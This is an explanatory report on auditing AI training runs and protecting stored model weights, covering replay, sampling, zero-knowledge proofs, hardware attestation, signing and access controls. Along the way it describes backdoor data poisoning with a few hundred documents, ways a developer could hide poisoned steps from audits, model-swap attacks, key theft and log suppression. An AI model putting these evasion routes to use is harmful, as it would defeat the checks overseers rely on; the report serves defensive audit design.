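A training step consists of many operations, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. The parties now hash the inputs and outputs of each operation, and the referee finds the first one where the inputs agree but the outputs don't. The referee then performs that operation to see who got it wrong, which takes about a hundredth of the computing power needed to run the model. A party can't change its claims between stages, because the hash of each checkpoint already covers the hashes of all the operations in that step.

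With 20 checkpoints at each stage, the parties repeat less than 6% of the training. For a model with eight billion weights, saving the weights alone takes a few hundred gigabytes. With 100 at each stage, they repeat about 1%, but the storage rises to a few terabytes.

Arun and colleagues' method guarantees the right result if at least one party is honest. If both are dishonest and agree, the referee has no dispute to settle. If they disagree, the referee will catch one and accept the other's false result. In an audit, one party could be an independent auditor who has replayed only a short segment, so nobody would have to pay for a second complete run. Srivastava and colleagues propose a similar search between a trainer and an auditor, with the useful rule that a trainer fails the audit if it refuses to reveal a requested hash in time.

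### Replaying a cluster's step on one device

Open-1B's training spread every step over 48 GPUs. Donaghy and colleagues have released a program that lets one device do the work of all 48 in turn. In the main part of the run, each GPU processed six small batches per step, so the program processes 288 batches to repeat one step. It adds up the gradients in the same grouping as the cluster, updates the weights, and compares a hash of the result with the published one. The program keeps only a few partial totals in memory and moves idle ones to disk, so an ordinary computer doesn't need enough memory for 48 sets of gradients.

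Judging by Gensyn's published speeds, one H100 would take about 15 minutes to replay a typical step and almost two and a half years to replay the whole run. Donaghy and colleagues therefore want many auditors to check different steps. If the auditors cover every step and all the hashes match, the chain from the starting weights to the final ones is complete, and small deviations can't add up as they can when checks allow a tolerance.

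Gensyn published a hash for every step but a full checkpoint only for every hundredth. An auditor who wants to check step 4,250 therefore has to start at step 4,200 and repeat the steps in between. Handing out whole blocks of 100 steps makes more sense. The run has about 810 blocks, and each would take an H100 about a day to repeat.

A volunteer's report of a match is only as reliable as the volunteer, and a dishonest developer could pose as several volunteers. Several unrelated auditors should therefore replay each block. Donaghy and colleagues don't give a figure for how much of the run outsiders have checked so far.

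Volunteers couldn't do this for a frontier model. With the same software and batch size, a single H100 would need about six days for one step of a model that used a trillion weights for every token, even if it could hold the model, so the auditor would need a cluster. Choi and colleagues suggest a partial solution. The auditor asks the developer to repeat a chosen segment and save checkpoints closer together, then picks one of the shorter segments and asks again, until the segment is small enough to check on the auditor's own machines.

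### How many steps to replay

If an auditor can afford to replay only some steps, the chance of catching a change depends mostly on how many steps the developer altered. For a run of *N* steps, *m* of them altered, an auditor who replays *k* steps chosen at random finds at least one altered step with a probability of about

1 − (1 − *m*/*N*)ᵏ

If only one step is altered, the probability is *k*/*N*. The table uses the actual number of steps in Open-1B's training, which was 80,957. At the main batch size of about 4.72 million tokens, 400 billion tokens would take roughly 85,000 steps. The actual number was lower mainly because Gensyn doubled the batch size for the last tenth of the training.

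| Steps replayed | 1 step altered | 250 steps altered | 1% of steps altered (810) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | 27% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 1.2% | 96% | 99.996% |
| 10,000 | 12% | Almost certain | Almost certain |

The auditor would have to replay about 77,000 steps, nearly the whole run, to have a 95% chance of catching one altered step. Sampling therefore works well for finding widespread cheating but not for finding a single change.

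The calculation assumes that the auditor picks each step separately. When checkpoints are 100 steps apart, checking 1,000 scattered steps would mean repeating about 34,000. Repeating ten random 100-step blocks would also check 1,000 steps and take far less work, but it is a weaker test if the altered steps are next to each other. A stretch of 810 altered steps would fill only about nine blocks, and ten random blocks would have about an 11% chance of including at least one of them.

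If the run can be replayed exactly, the developer can remove most of this cost by regenerating the saved state just before each of the 1,000 chosen steps. The auditor can check each state against the hash published during training, and then has to repeat only the chosen steps. As in *SciCheck*, the developer should learn which steps were chosen only after publishing the hashes.

### Small numbers of poisoned documents

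A few documents can be enough to plant a backdoor, which Donaghy and colleagues cite as a reason to distrust methods that only make cheating unlikely. They refer to *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly and colleagues, 2025). In that paper's main experiments, about 250 poisoned documents implanted a simple backdoor that made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. This number was enough for models from 600 million to 13 billion weights, although the largest had trained on far more clean text. It is unclear whether it would be enough for much larger models, or for more complicated behavior such as writing insecure code.

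Souly and colleagues spread the documents through the training data, so their result doesn't show that altering one step is enough. If a developer secretly did the same in a run like Open-1B's, the documents would fall in about 250 different steps, and an auditor who replayed 1,000 steps exactly would have about a 96% chance of replaying at least one of those steps.

A developer trying to avoid detection would try to pack the documents together. At the average length of Open-1B's documents, 250 of them would fill only about 7% of one step, and the same audit would then have a 1.2% chance of finding them. It isn't known whether a model would learn a lasting backdoor from a single step, because the weights change only slightly in each step and tens of thousands of later steps might erase the effect. A developer could also put the documents near the end of training, when fewer steps remain to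 erase the effect, so an auditor should probably replay all of the last few hundred steps as well as a random sample.

### Storage

Replay requires the optimizer's state as well as the weights. Under one common arrangement, each weight takes up 14 bytes: two for the 16-bit weight used in calculations, four for a more precise copy, and eight for two running averages that the optimizer keeps. A checkpoint of a trillion-weight model would then take up 14 terabytes. (Open-1B doesn't keep the precise copy, so it needs ten bytes per weight, which would make ten terabytes at that size.)

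If the larger model also trained for about 81,000 steps, the total would depend on how often the developer saved a checkpoint.

| Steps between checkpoints | Checkpoints kept | Total storage |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 810 | 11,340 TB |
| 1,000 | 81 | 1,134 TB |
| 10,000 | 8 | 112 TB |

Keeping every hundredth checkpoint of every model that an auditor might later want to examine would be very expensive. A developer that trains deterministically can save money by keeping a hash of each of these checkpoints, which takes up almost no space, and saving the full files only every 1,000 steps. It can then recreate the other checkpoints when an auditor asks for them, which isn't possible with ordinary training.

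### What a matching replay leaves open

Even a complete replay that matches perfectly checks only the run that the developer declared. The developer might have released a second model trained on other data, or fine-tuned the declared model for another day without telling anyone. Comparing the declared run's final hash with the hash of the released files would expose either.

A developer can also train many models and declare only one. Choi and colleagues let developers pick the number *r* in the seed so they can try different seeds. If a company trains 20 versions and releases the one that does best on a safety test, the history of that version is genuine, but its test score may partly reflect luck. Records of the abandoned versions would help the auditor judge how much luck contributed.

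Replay also can't show that openly declared data is harmless. Suppose an outsider publishes 250 poisoned web pages, and the developer's software collects them along with 240 million others. The pages appear in the data manifest with correct hashes, the model trains on them, and every replay matches. Donaghy and colleagues similarly note that their audit doesn't remove biases from a model but does identify exactly which data to examine. That is better than guessing, but someone still has to find the 250 bad pages among hundreds of millions.

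The auditor also needs access to the training data, weights and settings, which developers would probably not be willing to reveal, according to *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Choi and colleagues suggest running the check on an isolated cluster that both sides trust, so that only hashes leave the developer's control beforehand. The auditor would then have to confirm that the cluster runs the agreed program, and couldn't take the data away for a closer look.

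## Cryptographic proofs and hardware attestation of training

Zero-knowledge proofs and hardware attestation could let a developer prove facts about a training run without handing over the data and weights that an auditor would need to replay it. A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a calculation is correct and reveals nothing else about it. With hardware attestation, a chip records which software a machine has loaded and signs the record. Proofs are still very slow for large models. Attestation adds much less work, but the auditor has to trust the chip's maker and whoever has physical control of the machine.

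### How a zero-knowledge proof works

The developer starts by publishing a commitment to its data, its starting weights and its training program. A commitment is much like a hash, but it also mixes in a secret random number. If the developer published a plain hash of each document, an auditor could hash a well-known novel and find out whether the developer had trained on it. The random number prevents this, and if the developer later swaps the data, the commitment will still fail to match.

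Next, the developer trains the model and keeps the intermediate results. Suppose a model has a single weight, 2, and predicts by multiplying its input by that weight. For an input of 3, it predicts 6. If the right answer is 5, the error is 1, and the gradient is the error times the input, or 1 × 3 = 3. With a learning rate of 0.1, the new weight is 2 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.7. A real training step consists of an enormous number of small equations like these.

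To prove that they all hold, the developer encodes the numbers as polynomials, so that its claim becomes "these two polynomials are the same". Two different polynomials of degree *d* can agree at no more than *d* points. If the check uses a random point out of *p* possible ones, a false claim passes with a probability of at most

*d*/*p*

This is negligible when *d* is a few million and *p* has more than 70 digits. The developer discloses only a few values and masks them with random numbers so that nobody can recover the weights from them.

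Finally, the auditor checks the proof against the commitments. This takes far less computing than the training did, and the auditor never sees the data.

A proof of training covers only the exact statement proved. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), the developer proves that it got the final weights by applying an agreed program to public starting weights, using examples drawn from a committed data set. The program specifies how to draw the examples, measure the error and update the weights. The examples and the optimizer's state stay secret. The proof would still be valid if the data set contained the questions of a medical benchmark.

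An auditor could use ZkAudit, a system described in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), to check for benchmark questions in the training data. The developer first commits to the data and the model weights, and proves that the weights came from training on that data. Auditors can later choose a calculation, such as counting the benchmark questions in the data, and get a proof of the answer. The developer can't delete the questions by then because it has already committed to the data. But a count of exact matches would miss any questions that the developer had reworded before training.

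### From logistic regression to language models

*Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (Garg, Goel and colleagues, 2023) presented a proof covering the whole training of a logistic regression, a simple statistical model. The developer needed close to an hour of preparation and then just under ten minutes to produce the proof.

Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024) moved on to neural networks in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*. Their system, Kaizen, proves one training step at a time. Each proof also confirms that the previous proof was valid, so the final proof stays the same size however long the run is, as *Zero-Knowledge Proof-based Verifiable Decentralized Machine Learning in Communication Network* (2023) explains. The total proving time still grows with the number of steps. Kaizen takes about 15 minutes per step for an image classifier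 with ten million weights. At that speed, proving as many steps as Open-1B's training had would take more than two years, and Open-1B is about 160 times larger than the classifier.

The newest system, *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, October 2026), avoids this overhead by leaving training out of the proof. The developer instead proves how well the finished weights do on a test. The auditor first chooses the measure and an acceptable range of scores. The auditor chooses the test texts only after the developer has committed to the weights, so the developer can't train on those texts. The developer then calculates the score and proves that it came from the committed weights.

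This table gives the costs as Liang and colleagues report them.

| System | What the developer proves | Weights | Proving time | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | A complete training run | About 1,000 | 10 minutes, after about an hour of preparation | 350 MB |
| Abbaszadeh and colleagues | One training step | 10.1 million | 14.7 minutes | 1.63 MB |
| Liang and colleagues | One test of the finished weights on 512 tokens | 1.1 to 1.5 billion | 41 to 59 seconds, after 2 to 3.5 minutes to commit | 17 to 20 MB |

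The estimated proving time in the last system rises to only 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights. This is partly because more than half of the time for the smaller models is spent on one operation in attention, and the time for that operation depends heavily on the length of the text, roughly quadrupling when the length doubles.

Liang and colleagues estimated these times by timing the main operations separately, on made-up numbers in tables of the right size, and adding up the results. They didn't time a complete proof for a real model. The proof applies to a copy of the model with its weights rounded to whole numbers, which may answer slightly differently from the model customers use.

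In audit terms, this is a product test with a proof attached. It could be very useful for a release threshold, since the auditor would know that the company had tested the committed weights and reported the score honestly. It could even hint at what was in the training data, because a model that predicts one benchmark question suspiciously well may have memorized it. But a good score can't show how the developer obtained the weights, and Liang and colleagues warn against reading their certificate as a guarantee of provenance.

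### A proposal for frontier training

In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, a preprint dated 3 June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang propose a way to prove facts about the training itself at frontier scale. Nobody has yet built their design. The paper estimates that a first deployable version could exist within about 36 months and would slow training by less than 10%. It cites an earlier estimate that put the overhead of such proofs at a factor of about 500,000.

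The largest earlier system in its survey is *VeriLoRA* (2025), which takes about 250 seconds to prove one step of training a small adapter for a model with 13 billion weights. At that rate, a fine-tuning run of 1,000 steps would take almost three days to prove. Like the other systems, *VeriLoRA* replaces the GPU's floating-point numbers with whole numbers, so the proof covers a slightly different calculation from the one that produced the weights.

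Whole numbers are convenient because they allow shortcuts. Most of the work in training is multiplying large tables of numbers. To check that a table *C* really is the product of *A* and *B*, an auditor can choose a random column of numbers *r* and compare

*A*(*Br*) with *Cr*

This check takes much less work than multiplying *A* by *B* again, and a wrong *C* almost always fails it. With floating-point numbers, even a correct *C* can fail, because the additions on the two sides happen in different orders and round differently.

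Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues therefore give up this shortcut and check random entries one by one, following the GPU's rounding rules. Before training, the developer commits to the data, the starting weights and a description of the procedure. During training, the GPUs hash six intermediate results in each layer at every step. Once the developer can no longer change the hashes, the auditor picks steps and entries at random. The developer reruns those steps and proves that the chosen entries follow from the committed inputs.

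A developer could still invent a consistent set of hashes for a run that never happened. To prevent this, the auditor attaches a device to the cables between machines to hash the messages that pass through. The developer's entries then have to match the device's record.

If 1% of a table's entries are wrong, checking 4,605 random entries would miss all the errors with a probability of about 0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵, or 10⁻²⁰. The same check would almost certainly miss a single wrong entry.

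### Measured and projected costs

Only some of the proposal's figures come from experiments.

| Item | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Making training deterministic | 1.6% slower with texts of 2,048 tokens, 3.9% with 4,096 and 8.2% with 8,192 | Measured on a model with 7 billion weights and eight H100 GPUs |
| Hashing intermediate results | 0.5% to 1.5% slower | Estimated for software that nobody has written yet |
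| Proving one complete step for a model with 405 billion weights | About 7 hours on 1,024 GPUs | Calculated from an assumed proving speed |
| Proving everything the auditor asks for | About 0.33% of a $100 million training budget | Calculated from the same assumption |
| A first deployable version | About 36 months | Forecast |

The determinism figures are the most reliable, and they agree reasonably well with other measurements on a single type of GPU. The hashing estimate is optimistic, since the paper reports that a simpler version slowed training by 1.6% to 3.3%. Those figures would put the total between 3.2% and 11.5%, which could slightly exceed the single-digit target.

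Large runs also split the work of each layer among the GPUs in a machine. In Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' tests, the deterministic settings for combining the GPUs' results cut communication speed by 64% or 89%. They calculate that even the 64% loss could make each step take 6% to 10% longer. They think the real effect would be smaller, because GPUs can calculate while they communicate, but they haven't tested this on a full run.

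The cost of proving depends on how much the auditor wants to check. For a run of 100,000 steps, the 0.33% would pay for proofs of ten complete steps and 10,600 smaller pieces. If the developer had altered 1% of the steps, ten random ones would have only about a 10% chance of including an altered step. The smaller checks reach many more steps, but each covers only an operation or a few layers. Proving 1,000 complete steps would almost certainly catch the developer, as replaying them would, but it would cost about $14 million, or 14% of the training budget.

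By the paper's figures, training such a model takes about ten million GPU-hours, or 100 per step. Proving one step while keeping the data and weights secret takes about 7,000 GPU-hours, even though the proof covers only a sample of the entries. An auditor allowed to see the data and weights could replay the same step about 70 times with that much compute.

The method may not work. Backpropagation is the part of a training step that calculates how to adjust each weight, and nobody has yet produced a zero-knowledge proof of it for a full language model in the GPU's own arithmetic. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call producing one their highest-risk milestone and say that a fundamental obstacle would force them to redesign the protocol.

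An honest developer could also fail the check. GPUs occasionally make random errors without any warning, and the paper estimates that a run of this size would have between 100 and 1,000 of them. If the auditor sampled one, it would look exactly like tampering. A dishonest developer might disguise small changes as hardware errors.

The design covers only pretraining of dense models, which use all their weights for every token. It doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, which use only some of their weights for each token. It also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, so an auditor couldn't use it to check whether a grader saw the model's reasoning.

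Verification of training looks most promising for the narrow claim that a run stayed below a stated amount of computing. The EU's AI Act, for example, sets a threshold of about 10²⁵ operations for models it presumes to pose systemic risk. A developer that wanted to hide extra computing would have to use a larger model, more data or more steps. A larger model wouldn't match the description the developer committed to, and a device on the cables would count the extra steps. If the developer used twice the declared data, half of the steps would contain undeclared text, so seven random checks would catch it with a probability of 1 − (1/2)⁷, or about 99%. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put the cost of all these checks at $15,000 to $25,000.

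### How a chip attests to software

Hardware attestation gives the auditor evidence that a machine ran approved software. It doesn't prove any of the arithmetic, so the auditor relies on that software to do the training correctly.

Most servers have a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip with its own signing key. When the machine starts, each piece of software hashes the next piece before running it and sends the hash to the chip. The chip keeps a running value, *r*, and updates it with each new hash, *m*:

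*r*ₙₑᵥᵥ = H(*r*ₒₗ𝒹, *m*)

Software can't set *r* directly, so its final value depends on everything the machine loaded and in what order. If somebody replaces the operating system, *r* changes, and nothing that loads afterwards can restore the original value.

To check the machine, an auditor sends it a random number. The chip signs *r* together with that number, which shows that the signature is new. A certificate from the manufacturer shows that the signing key belongs to a genuine chip. The auditor then compares *r* with the value the approved software should produce.

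A training step can use the same mechanism. The approved program hashes its code, settings, data and starting checkpoint before training begins, hashes the new weights when it finishes, and adds the hashes to the chip's record. The signature then ties the new weights to the inputs.

The chip measures software when it loads, so if an engineer later logs in and changes something in memory, the measurement won't show it. The approved software therefore has to block logins and record every input, and the auditor has to be confident that it does. This is hard to achieve for a training system built on millions of lines of other people's code.

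### AICert

AICert is an early prototype from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, and Mithril Security, a start-up. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) describes how AICert records hashes of the firmware, system files, training configuration, data and resulting weights in a signed bill of materials for the model.

The AICert prototype works with GPUs, but only for fine-tuning on publicly available data on Microsoft's Azure cloud. It uses a virtual TPM, and because Microsoft's cloud provides this software version of the TPM chip, the auditor has to trust Microsoft too. Aguirre and Millet acknowledge that no third party had audited AICert and that its robustness was untested. They don't report how much it slows training.

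They also claim a verifier could confirm that fine-tuning introduced no backdoors. This claim is too strong, and they themselves list detecting poisoned models and data as a limitation.

### Attestation across a cluster

A TPM covers the software on the host computer, but most of the training happens on the GPUs. NVIDIA's recent data-centre GPUs have a confidential-computing mode in which the GPU can attest to its firmware and encrypt its communication with the host, so the signed record can extend to the GPU as well.

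A frontier run would need hardware attestation on every machine. With 1,024 GPUs, eight to a machine, the auditor would have to check 128 machines, and each would have to reject messages from any machine that hadn't passed. A single unapproved machine could add false gradients to every step. According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, NVIDIA's current system has neither the interface nor the speed to keep an attested record of all the traffic between GPUs inside a machine.

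The slowdown comes mainly from encrypting data as it moves between processors. Signing the record takes almost no time. GPUs in a training cluster exchange gradients at every step, so a test of inference on one GPU doesn't reliably predict the slowdown when training on a thousand.

### Attacks on protected hardware

Companies usually use protected hardware to run private work on somebody else's machines. In an audit of a developer that owns its cluster, the developer is the party that might cheat, and it has the machines in its own building and can spend months attacking them.

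An attacker can put a probe between a processor and its memory to record or alter the data that passes between them. Researchers have recovered signing keys from commercial protected processors this way. An attacker can also disturb a chip's power supply to make it skip a security check. Side-channel attacks work out a secret from indirect signs, such as how long an operation takes or how much power it draws.

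A developer stealing a chip's signing key would be especially damaging. It could sign a record of a training run that never took place, and the auditor would see a valid signature from a genuine chip. Keeping the machines with an independent cloud company would make theft harder, as would seals and surprise inspections. The manufacturer can revoke a key it knows is stolen, but a developer that stole one would not report it.

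Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that hardware designed to verify training would take six to ten years, and they doubt that rival countries would trust chips from a handful of companies.

### Choosing between them

| | Zero-knowledge proof | Hardware attestation |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the auditor must trust | The cryptographers and the authors of the proof software | The chip's maker, whoever guards the machines and the authors of the training software |
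| What stays hidden | Data, weights and, in some designs, the structure of the model | Data and weights, if the approved software keeps them private |
| What the auditor learns | The committed inputs and outputs fit the stated calculation | A machine loaded certain software, which recorded certain inputs and outputs |
| What can go unnoticed | Anything outside the statement, and small errors if the proof uses sampling | Anything the software doesn't record, and a stolen key or altered chip |

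Attestation is more practical than cryptographic proof for a frontier run today, although nobody has shown it working at that scale. Proofs would be better for two countries that distrust each other's suppliers, but the only proof design for frontier training also depends on a device that monitors the network. A developer could combine the two by attesting to the whole run and proving a few randomly chosen calculations. It would then have to defeat both to hide a widespread change.

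Like a replay of the training run, cryptographic proofs and hardware attestation can certify a bad training process, such as one that uses poisoned data, and neither shows that the developer did no other training. Comparing hashes would expose an undeclared model that the developer released, but not one it used only internally.

An undeclared run could also come before the declared one. Suppose a company must stay under a computing limit. It trains a model in secret for three months, then declares a new run and commits to the secret model's weights as the starting point. The declared run is short and every proof is valid. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues leave proving the origin of the starting weights to a later version of their protocol. An auditor could prevent this by requiring the company to generate the starting weights from an agreed random seed. To rule out other secret runs, the auditor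 would have to account for all the company's processors, as when checking a claimed pause.

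## Protecting stored weights from undetected change

After training ends, the weights are ordinary files that nobody should change. An auditor can check for tampering by comparing a hash taken today with an earlier one, without replaying or proving anything. But the weights may stay in storage for years, and the comparison works only if nobody could also have changed the earlier hash.

In *AI Integrity*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) are particularly concerned about "model swap" attacks, in which an attacker trains a poisoned model separately and puts it in place of the real one. These attacks are harder to detect than cruder tampering because the poisoned model might perform as well as the original. Setting some weights to zero or adding random noise, by contrast, leaves obvious zeros or makes the model suddenly worse at predicting text.

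### Hashing a two-terabyte model

A model with a trillion weights takes up about 2 TB at two bytes per weight. An ordinary hash function has to process a file from beginning to end. At a gigabyte a second, that would take about 33 minutes, and a mismatch wouldn't show which part had changed. Developers can solve both problems with a hash tree, or Merkle tree. The software splits the model into pieces and hashes each one, then combines the hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until only one hash, the root, remains.

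This example uses four pieces and a two-digit toy hash. To combine two hashes, the software multiplies the first by 3, adds the second and keeps the last two digits.

| | Original model | After somebody alters piece 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Piece 1 | 12 | 12 |
| Piece 2 | 45 | 45 |
| Piece 3 | 07 | 58 |
| Piece 4 | 80 | 80 |
| Pieces 1 and 2 | 3 × 12 + 45 = 81 | 81 |
| Pieces 3 and 4 | 3 × 7 + 80 = 101, so 01 | 3 × 58 + 80 = 254, so 54 |
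| Root | 3 × 81 + 1 = 244, so 44 | 3 × 81 + 54 = 297, so 97 |

The root changes from 44 to 97. To find the altered piece, an auditor works down from the root. The hash for pieces 1 and 2 still matches, so the change must be in the other half, where only piece 3 differs. (An attacker could easily find a false piece 3 that also hashed to 07. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash.)

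Someone who has only piece 3 and the trusted root can check that piece with two other hashes, 80 and 81. If the software cut a 2 TB model into 2,048 pieces of just under a gigabyte, checking one piece would take 11 other hashes, or 352 bytes. Processors can also hash different pieces at the same time, so 64 of them, with storage fast enough to keep up, would cut the 33 minutes to about half a minute.

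For a single model, a plain list of hashes works nearly as well, since 2,048 hashes take up only about 65 kilobytes. Trees are more useful for collections with millions of entries.

### Signing the files

OMS, the Open Source Security Foundation's model-signing format, uses a signed manifest like the one CoSAI recommends. The software stores the signature separately, so the model's files don't change (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*).

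The manifest can cover the configuration files and the tokenizer as well as the weights. Somebody could change a model's answers without changing its weights, for example by editing the tokenizer so that it gives the model the wrong numbers for certain words.

To verify a model, the recipient hashes the files again and compares the results with the manifest. The recipient then checks the signature with the signer's public key and confirms that the key belongs to the expected company. This last check is easy to forget, but without it an attacker could replace the model and sign a manifest for the replacement with a different key. The hashes would match and the signature would be valid. In the verification command in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the user therefore specifies the expected signer and the service that vouches for that identity.

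Maruseac and colleagues hope to add other information to the signed manifest, such as the sources of the training data and the hardware used. An auditor would still have to check those entries against the training records.

### Keeping the signing key safe

Anyone who copies a company's private key can sign models in the company's name. A key stored as a file on an engineer's laptop is only as safe as the laptop. A hardware device that signs files without releasing the key is safer, and the signing software *model-signing 1.1.1* supports such devices. The company can also get a certificate from an outside authority confirming that the key belongs to the company. It could issue its own certificate, but Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* warns that many organizations' security policies discourage this.

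Sigstore, an open-source signing service, removes the need to store a signing key. The signer logs in with an existing account, and Sigstore issues a certificate for a temporary key that expires within minutes. An attacker has no long-lived key to steal but could take over the account instead. Automated jobs can also sign this way, so an attacker who controls a job can get a valid signature, as happened to TanStack.

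### A public log of signatures

Suppose a company signs and publishes a model in March. In May, an employee with signing rights fine-tunes a copy so that it inserts security flaws into one ministry's software. The employee signs the copy and sends it only to that ministry. The signature is valid, and the ministry has no reason to compare its copy's hash with anyone else's.

Sigstore can expose the second version because it records each signing in a public log that accepts additions but no changes. The ministry's software checks for proof that the signature is in the log, and will reject the model if the employee keeps the signature out. If the employee records the signature, anyone at the company who monitors the log will see a signing in May that nobody approved.

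The log is a hash tree, so proving that a given entry is among a billion in the log takes only about 30 hashes. A similar proof shows that today's log still contains all of yesterday's entries. A dishonest log operator could still show the ministry one log and the company another, so independent observers need to compare the root hashes they receive.

If the company's leaders ordered the second version, the company's own monitoring won't raise an alarm. Outsiders would have to watch the log and ask about the extra hash. The hash may have an innocent explanation, such as a quantized version, and the log doesn't show what the model does. OMS also allows bare keys and private Sigstore logs, which don't necessarily leave a public record.

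A company could also log the hash of a model's unpublished weights, and an auditor could later use the hash to check that the weights hadn't changed.

### Who signs models now

OpenSSF has helped build OMS signing into two sites where people download models, NVIDIA's NGC and Google's Kaggle. NVIDIA signs models just before publishing them on NGC.

According to Google (2025), signatures let users verify that a model is exactly the one its developers created. If a company signs a model only at publication, the signature shows this only if nobody swapped the weights between the end of training and signing.

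Customers who use a model only through a company's service never receive its weights, so they can't check a signature on them. The company has to check the files on its own servers, and an auditor has to confirm that it does. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* introduces a tool for checking models in clusters managed with Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software on many machines.

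### Separate duties and approval by two people

Signatures are much less useful if the people who can change the weights can also sign them. A company should therefore give these duties to different people. Replacing the stored weights with a signed false model would then require both a storage administrator, who can replace the file, and someone on the release team, who can sign it.

*Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024), guidance from the US standards institute NIST, gives high priority to protecting weights from unauthorized changes. It recommends that companies allow only indirect access to weights, for example through a service that runs the model, and consider preventing all human access. It also recommends extra protections in proportion to the risk, including hashes, signatures and approval by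 several people.

Two-person approval helps protect weights against alteration and theft. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft from a non-profit task force, emphasizes it for operations on the most sensitive models and the keys that protect them. For operations on weights, at least one of the two people must have the highest level of vetting. Under the draft, technology should enforce the rule, for example by splitting a key between two people. If the key is 52, one person might hold 81 and the other 71. Adding these and keeping the last two digits gives 52, but neither number alone reveals anything about the key.

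Suppose 20 people can approve a change, and each has an independent 1% chance of working for an attacker. The chance that at least one does is about 18%, but the chance that at least two do is 1.7%. The benefit of requiring two approvals could be smaller than this suggests, because an intelligence service that recruits one employee may recruit a second, and a manager can pressure a subordinate to approve. An attacker who takes over the approval system may not need help from any of the approvers.

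As with graders, each approval should cover one exact version, which the model's hash identifies better than a name such as "release candidate 3".

Banerjee and Aarne point out that senior executives can often override security controls. Such controls don't protect against the executives who can override them, so an auditor should ask who can grant exceptions and read every exception granted.

### Access logs that administrators can't edit

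An alteration to stored weights should be easier to spot in the access logs than a theft. Servers read the weights whenever they load the model, so a thief's copying may look like a routine read. But nobody should write to the files of a finished release, so a single write is enough reason to investigate.

An administrator who controls the storage server can usually edit its logs, so the server should immediately send each entry to a system run by another team, which keeps it in write-once storage. The administrator could still stop the server from sending entries for ten minutes, swap the weights and then let the server resume. If the server normally sends a numbered message every minute, the other team can see that ten are missing.

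An administrator with full control of the server could fake those messages. The company should therefore also hash the weights regularly on a machine the administrator doesn't control and compare the result with the signed manifest. Booth and colleagues recommend continuously monitoring the integrity of weights, and an auditor could measure how often the company actually checks. If it hashes the weights once a month, a swapped model could be in use for weeks before anyone notices.

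### Archiving releases

Companies sometimes need an old model again. If a hospital reports in November that a model gave dangerous advice in April, investigators need the exact weights used in April, along with the tokenizer, configuration files, manifest, signature and approvals. Keeping three copies of a 2 TB release takes 6 TB, so 20 releases a year would take 120 TB. That is less storage than nine checkpoints of the same model would take if they included the optimizer's state.

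The company should keep a list of releases and their hashes somewhere the archive's administrators can't change, because a signature alone won't reveal that one signed release has been swapped for another. Suppose the company withdraws version 4.1 because it helps people make weapons, and replaces it with version 4.2. If someone then copies version 4.1, with its genuine signature, into the folder for version 4.2, the signature will still be valid. Only a separate record of the hash for version 4.2 will expose the switch.

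Old files can also become corrupted without tampering, because disks sometimes fail silently. If the company rehashes its archive regularly and one copy no longer matches, the separate hashes show which piece is damaged, and staff can restore that piece from another copy.

Booth and colleagues give archiving a low priority, by which they mean it is beneficial but generally no more important than most other tasks. That ranking may suit a company mainly concerned with preventing attacks, but archiving is much more important for an auditor, because without the old files nobody can repeat the tests on which a company based its approval.

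### Security levels and outside checks

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the research organization RAND, defines five security levels. Irregular, a company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, says in a summary with the same title that the report covers 38 types of attack and a range of attackers, from opportunistic criminals to well-funded states. Security Level 5 (SL5) is meant to withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states.

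These levels are mainly about theft, as is the follow-up, RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), which defines five levels for protecting know-how from disclosure. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares the policies of 12 developers, similarly describes weight security as preventing unauthorized people from accessing the weights. Banerjee and Aarne argue that alteration has received too little attention and that nobody has defined equivalent levels for it.

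Keeping attackers out helps against both theft and tampering, but some controls work only against theft. The SL5 draft limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the most sensitive weights. At one megabyte a second, copying a 2 TB model would take about 23 days. The limit wouldn't stop an intruder from altering the weights in place, because that doesn't require copying them out.

The SL5 draft includes integrity among its aims. It allows only tested and signed code to run on systems with direct access to the weights, and its integrity controls also cover the chips' firmware and start-up process. A company could follow those controls and still not notice that someone had replaced a stored file. However, the draft deliberately concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, so later versions may add rules for stored weights.

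NIST's guidance and the SL5 draft describe what companies should do, and developers' policies mostly describe the developers' plans. None of these documents shows that the controls work. Outsiders can check the signature on a published model, but they need the company's cooperation to check two-person approval, access logs and archives.

With the company's cooperation, the tests are fairly simple. An auditor could ask one employee to try to sign a dummy model without a second approval, or ask an administrator to try to delete a log entry. The auditor could also change one byte in a copy of the weights and time how long an alarm takes to go off. To test the archive, the auditor could ask the company to restore a release from a year ago, then compare the restored copy's hash with one the company sent to an outsider at the time of release.

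### When to take the first hash

A valid signature shows that a file hasn't changed since someone signed it, but not whether training was already compromised. Tests of the finished model may not reveal this either, so it matters when the file is first hashed.

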